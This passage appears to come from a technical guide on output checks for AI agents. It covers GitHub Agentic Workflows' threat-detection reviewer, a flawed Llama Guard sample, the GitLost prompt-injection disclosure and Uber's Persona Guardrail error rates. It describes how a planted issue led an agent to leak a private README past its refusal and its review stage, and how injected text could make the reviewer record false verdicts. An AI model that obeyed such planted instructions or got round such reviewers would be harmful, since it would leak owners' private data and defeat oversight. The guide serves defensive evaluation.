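The redaction step looks for exact matches, so it misses a key that the agent has reformatted. It also leaves three characters visible, which matters little for a 40-character key but reveals a good part of a short password. GitHub says the step covers all files in the agent's output folder, but its diagram lists only five file types and omits `.patch`, the type that holds proposed code changes. If the list is complete, a key in a code change would reach the reviewer unmasked. A team could test this by running a workflow with a fake secret in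 a code change.

### What the reviewer reads and reports

The reviewer is a language model instructed to look for security threats. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, it reads the proposed comments, issues and code changes, along with the workflow's instructions, which help it judge what is legitimate. A new network address in the code might be suspicious in a workflow that corrects spelling, but normal in one that adds a connection to the courier. The reviewer sees only these files, not the live repository, so it can't look up where a passage came from.

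It returns three verdicts and a list of reasons:

```json
{
  "prompt_injection": false,
  "secret_leak": true,
  "malicious_patch": false,
  "reasons": ["The comment contains an access token"]
}
```

A malicious patch is a code change that adds a backdoor or another weakness. The reasons help a developer recognise a false alarm.

The reviewer has the same weakness as the judge in Rebuff, because the text it reads may contain an injection. To protect how the verdict is recorded, GitHub makes the reviewer run a command that accepts only a complete verdict and saves it to a private file, according to the detection software's README, *gh-aw-threat-detection*. The software ignores everything else the reviewer writes, so a fake verdict quoted from a comment has no effect. But a comment could still cause the reviewer to record three false verdicts itself.

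By default, the reviewer uses the same AI engine as the agent, such as Claude, Copilot or Codex, so text that misled the agent may be more likely to mislead the reviewer too. The developer can choose another engine for the review, which might reduce this risk.

A draft specification from GitHub recommends a quick check first, followed by a full review only if the check finds something suspicious or is inconclusive. This saves money on harmless output, but any leak the quick check misses never reaches the full review. If each check had a recall of 90% and their errors were independent, the two together would catch 81% of leaks. The README instead describes a single pass. Either way, the review is a separate model run that the team pays for on top of the agent's run.

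### Threats, warnings and failed reviews

| Result of the review | What happens |
|---|---|
| No threat | The publishing jobs run |
| Warning | The output goes through, but a person must review a code change before the project adopts it |
| Threat | The run fails with the reasons, and the publishing jobs do not start |
| The review breaks down | The workflow stops, and the publishing jobs do not start |

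Warnings are for less serious findings. If the agent proposed a code change, GitHub creates the pull request (the page where people discuss a proposed change) and requests corrections in a review, with the reason and a link to the logs. A warning is enough for a suspicious line of code, which does no harm to the project until someone merges it. But anyone can read a pull request or comment in a public repository as soon as it appears, so a shop should block the output on any sign of a leaked key.

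According to the documentation, the review fails closed, unlike the checks in OpenAI's library with their default settings. The README describes an exception for when the reviewer runs but never records a valid verdict. By default, the software retries once. If that fails too, a workflow in warn mode proceeds as though the review had succeeded. Failures of the AI engine or the configuration still stop the run. Warn mode is on unless a particular setting is `false`, so a team that relies on the review to fail closed should check that setting in its compiled workflow.

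Large code changes can also cause a review to time out. GitHub's suggestions include splitting the change, allowing more time and truncating the content before analysis. Truncating is risky if the publishing job uses the full version, because the model hasn't reviewed the rest.

### Adding instructions and scanners

A developer can add instructions to the review and run other tools before or after it. For the shop's public repository, the settings might look like this:

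```yaml
safe-outputs:
  add-comment:
  threat-detection:
    prompt: |
      Comments may discuss only the code in this repository.
      Flag text from any other repository or internal document.
    post-steps:
      - name: Check for credentials
        uses: trufflesecurity/trufflehog@main
        with:
          path: /tmp/gh-aw/threat-detection/
```

GitHub adds the text under `prompt` to its default instructions, so a developer can't remove the standard checks by accident. Tools under `steps` run before the model's review, and those under `post-steps` run after it. Setting `engine: false` turns the model off and leaves only the added tools.

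TruffleHog, one of the credential scanners in the SecretSifter benchmark, complements the earlier redaction step, which finds the secrets that the workflow itself uses, whatever their format. TruffleHog can find other keys, such as one the agent copied from an old file, if it recognises their format. One of GitHub's samples runs it with the option `--only-verified`, which limits the results to keys that TruffleHog has confirmed with the issuer. This removes most false alarms, but it would miss a key to the shop's own ordering system, because TruffleHog cannot verify it. The team should also make the job fail when TruffleHog finds a key, because printing the finding does not block the output.

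GitHub also has a fixed rule for files that control how people build and test the software, which packages it installs and how AI agents behave in the repository. By default, a change to one of these files requires a person's approval, according to GitHub's table of options, but the text above the table says that GitHub rejects the change. Either way, the rule is stricter than the model's review in one respect, because the wording of an issue cannot affect whether the rule applies to a protected file.

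### A sample check that passes unsafe text

The documentation also shows how to add Llama Guard 3, a model from Meta that labels text as safe or unsafe. The sample sends it the agent's proposed output and tests the reply with this line:

```js
const isSafe = result.message?.content.toLowerCase().includes('safe');
```

The line converts the reply to lower case and checks whether it contains "safe". "Unsafe" also contains "safe", so the check passes both labels and never reports the threats Llama Guard finds. If the reply is missing, for example because the model failed to load, the check reports that Llama Guard detected a threat. A developer who saw that message could easily conclude that the check worked.

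GitHub's *Threat Detection* already contained the line in April 2026 and still had it in June, though GitHub had by then updated the sample to use the new `post-steps` setting. The page also refers readers to a fuller version in the project's repository.

Llama Guard puts its label on the first line of the reply, so a better test would require that line to be exactly "safe":

```js
const label = result.message?.content.trim().split('\n')[0].toLowerCase();
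const isSafe = label === 'safe';
```

This version also blocks the output if the reply is missing or has an unexpected form. However, Meta designed Llama Guard to detect harmful content such as violence and hate speech, so it might pass a comment that contains a key.

Testing the original line with a single known leak would have revealed the mistake, as it would for the NeMo rule that never fires because of a missing backslash. With only harmless comments, the check would have passed them all and the developer would have recorded a false positive rate of zero. A useful test set for this workflow would include at least one text for each verdict: a comment with a fake key, a reply that obeys a planted instruction and a code change with an obvious backdoor. The team should send each one through the whole pipeline and confirm that the publishing job does not start, because the error may lie between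 the model's verdict and the action, as it does here. It should repeat the test whenever it changes the model or the settings.

### GitLost

In early July 2026, Noma Labs, the research arm of Noma Security, disclosed an attack on Agentic Workflows that it called GitLost. The researchers planted a request in an issue they opened in a public repository, and the agent then read a file in a private repository and posted its contents in a public comment. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that the researchers used their own repositories, so they exposed nobody else's data.

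According to the settings quoted in MCP Directory's *GitLost*, the workflow started when someone assigned an issue. The agent could read the code, issues and pull requests of its own repository, and it could propose a comment but no code changes. These permissions did not cover the private repository, but the researchers had separately given the agent's GitHub tool an access token that did. This token was also read-only, which was enough for the attack.

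The comment got past both the agent's model and the review stage, which was active. Accounts differ on which safeguard the researchers had to work around. Expert Insights describes the model refusing the request in one form and accepting it in another, while MCP Directory attributes the bypass to the review.

The published text was a README with a title and a one-line description. It was confidential only because it came from a private repository. It contained no key, credential label or random-looking string, so neither TruffleHog nor the redaction step could have caught it. The comment named the repository, but the reviewer could not check whether it was private. A model that reads only the finished text may be unable to recognise such a leak, however capable it is.

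Checking where the text came from would be more reliable. If a workflow that anyone can trigger has read from a private repository, the software could hold the workflow's comment until a person approves it. MCP Directory recommends an alert whenever an agent reads a repository other than the one that started the run. Neither measure depends on the wording of the request or the response. GitHub had announced in March that it would add controls based on whether a repository is public or private.

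GitHub already had a filter for public repositories that normally removes content from people who are not owners, members or collaborators. If the researchers posted the issue from an account with one of those roles, the filter would have let it through. The filter might have blocked an outsider's issue before it reached the agent, so the attack may be harder in practice than in the demonstration.

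Noma told GitHub about the problem before publishing, and SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that it published with GitHub's knowledge. GitHub had not changed the code by the time of the disclosure. Noma had proposed a note in the documentation to warn teams about sharing keys between repositories, but GitHub had not added one when The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* covered the case. GitHub did not answer questions from The Register, a technology news site.

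Several developers objected that GitLost was not a vulnerability, because the researchers had chosen to give the agent such a broad token. GitHub's documentation already advised limiting access to as few repositories as possible. The developers are right about the cause, since a token for the public repository alone would have prevented the leak. But a review stage is partly meant to catch the results of such mistakes, and it missed this one, though a single case can't show how often it would fail.

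### Keeping secrets away from the agent

GitHub's other defence is to keep credentials out of the agent's reach. In an ordinary automated job on GitHub, every program can read the same settings and environment variables, including any keys in them. An agent that obeys a planted instruction could find those keys and publish them. Microsoft (2026) showed that another vendor's coding agent could expose keys it had access to, a flaw the vendor has since fixed.

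GitHub's *Under the hood*, a blog post from March 2026, explains how Agentic Workflows keep the agent separate from credentials. The agent runs in its own container, an isolated environment with limited access to files and the network. It sends requests for its language model to a proxy outside the container, which adds the key. A gateway does the same for the agent's tools. A firewall limits which websites the agent can contact. Coding agents also need compilers and many other programs from the host machine, so GitHub gives them read-only access to the machine's files and hides selected folders.

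If the container works as intended, this separation prevents the agent from leaking the model key in any wording or encoding, because the agent never receives the key. Recall and false positive rates measure detection, so they don't apply here. The restrictions can still stop legitimate work, for example when the agent needs a website that the firewall blocks. GitHub describes this as a trade-off between security and usefulness.

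However, the agent can still use credentials it can't read. GitHub warns that the proxy does not authenticate code inside the agent's container, so a malicious program there might be able to make model calls at the team's expense. Similarly, in GitLost, the token never appeared in the comment, but the agent could use it to read a private file and publish the contents.

Limiting what an agent's token can read protects confidential data in the same way that hiding a key from the agent protects the key. Suppose the reviewer caught 90% of attempts to leak a private file. An attacker who opened 20 issues, each an independent attempt, would have about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of succeeding at least once. If the token covered only the public repository, the chance would be zero because the agent could not read the file.

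The shop's assistant can use both measures. The lookup software should hold the courier's key, so that the model receives only the delivery status. It should also return only the logged-in customer's orders, whatever order number the model supplies. The output check then has less to protect, mainly the system prompt and that customer's data. The check is still needed, because the assistant must read some confidential data to answer questions about orders.

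### Error rates and Persona Guardrail

Neither GitHub's documentation nor the README gives error rates for the reviewer. The README calls detection advisory and warns against treating a "safe" result as a guarantee. GitHub's *Making secret scanning more trustworthy*, which covers a separate product for finding credentials in code, says that too many false alarms make developers slower to fix real leaks.

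The README describes how to rerun the detector on the files from an earlier run, with a different model or extra instructions. GitHub intends this for the detector's maintainers, but a team could measure its own error rates in a similar way. If the detector raised no false alarms on 300 harmless past outputs, the 3/n rule would put the upper limit for the false positive rate at about 1%. To estimate recall, the team would need to test outputs with planted leaks.

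Published measurements exist for a similar check at Uber. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that checks customers' requests and the assistant's replies. The model judges whether each text fits the assistant's purpose, rather than looking only for attacks. For example, a travel assistant should not give medical advice, even if the advice is harmless.

The researchers compared four designs for these checks, but for this comparison they published ratings rather than error rates:

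| Design | Classification performance | Works for other assistants | Operational complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to stored examples | Low | Low | High |
| Fine-tuned classifier | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Stored examples first, language model for unclear cases | High | High | High |
| Language model with written rules | High | High | Low |

Uber chose the last design. When an assistant gains a new function, the team can edit the rules without retraining the model or collecting new examples.

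The paper gives error rates for different sets of rules. The test used 2,000 requests and replies for four types of assistant. The guardrail should have blocked 996 of them, some because they were attacks and others because they were outside the assistant's purpose.

| What the model receives | Attacks caught | Out-of-scope texts caught | Overall recall | False positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
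| General description of the assistant | 92.6% | 57.3% | 75.0% | 3.7% |
| List of what is allowed | 96.8% | 83.3% | 90.1% | 3.7% |
| Same list, revised after studying errors | 97.0% | 93.5% | 95.3% | 3.6% |
| List of what is forbidden | 87.2% | 14.5% | 51.0% | 8.7% |
| Both lists | 99.2% | 96.8% | 98.0% | 8.2% |

In the test by Pal and colleagues, a list of forbidden content did badly on texts that were out of scope but looked like competent work. The GitLost comment was such a text, because it was polite and accurate but the workflow should never have published it. GitHub's default review looks for three kinds of threat, so adding a list of what the workflow may publish, as in the shop's settings above, may help. Pal and colleagues did not include attacks planted in documents or tool results, so their test does not show how much it would help.

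They consider the revised list of allowed content the best option because it had the highest accuracy. Using both lists caught more but raised over twice as many false alarms. If 10 in 10,000 of the shop's replies were bad, even the revised list would have a precision of less than 3%.

The researchers revised the list after studying errors on the same test, which could have inflated its score. They then repeated the exercise using only half of the data, and the revised list still had a recall of about 95% on the other half. About 17% of the messages in the main collection are repeats, so some may have appeared in both halves. The results also combine requests and replies, so the error rates of the output check alone are unknown.

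The choice of model involved a similar trade-off. The model Uber uses wrongly blocked at most 1% of harmless requests in a separate test, but let through 15% of a set of general attacks. A larger model let through 7%, wrongly blocked up to 4% of harmless requests and took 150 milliseconds instead of 95. Uber needs an answer within about 100 milliseconds because customers are waiting. GitHub's reviewer has no such limit, so a team could use a slower and more capable model for it.

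Pal and colleagues report that in production the guardrail wrongly blocks less than 1% and wrongly allows less than 2%, but they don't say how many labelled examples these figures rest on. The system also rejects prompts above a fixed length before the model reads them, and these make up 2.1% of traffic. If rejected texts don't reach the assistant or the customer, the wrongly blocked figure must exclude most of them.

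In another test, several AI models attacked the guardrail over multiple attempts. Even when the attackers had the complete list of allowed content, the guardrail blocked over 85% of the strongest model's attacks, and it blocked at least 90% in the other scenarios. The attacking models refused to write attacks 17% to 71% of the time on the first attempt, so a determined person might do better.
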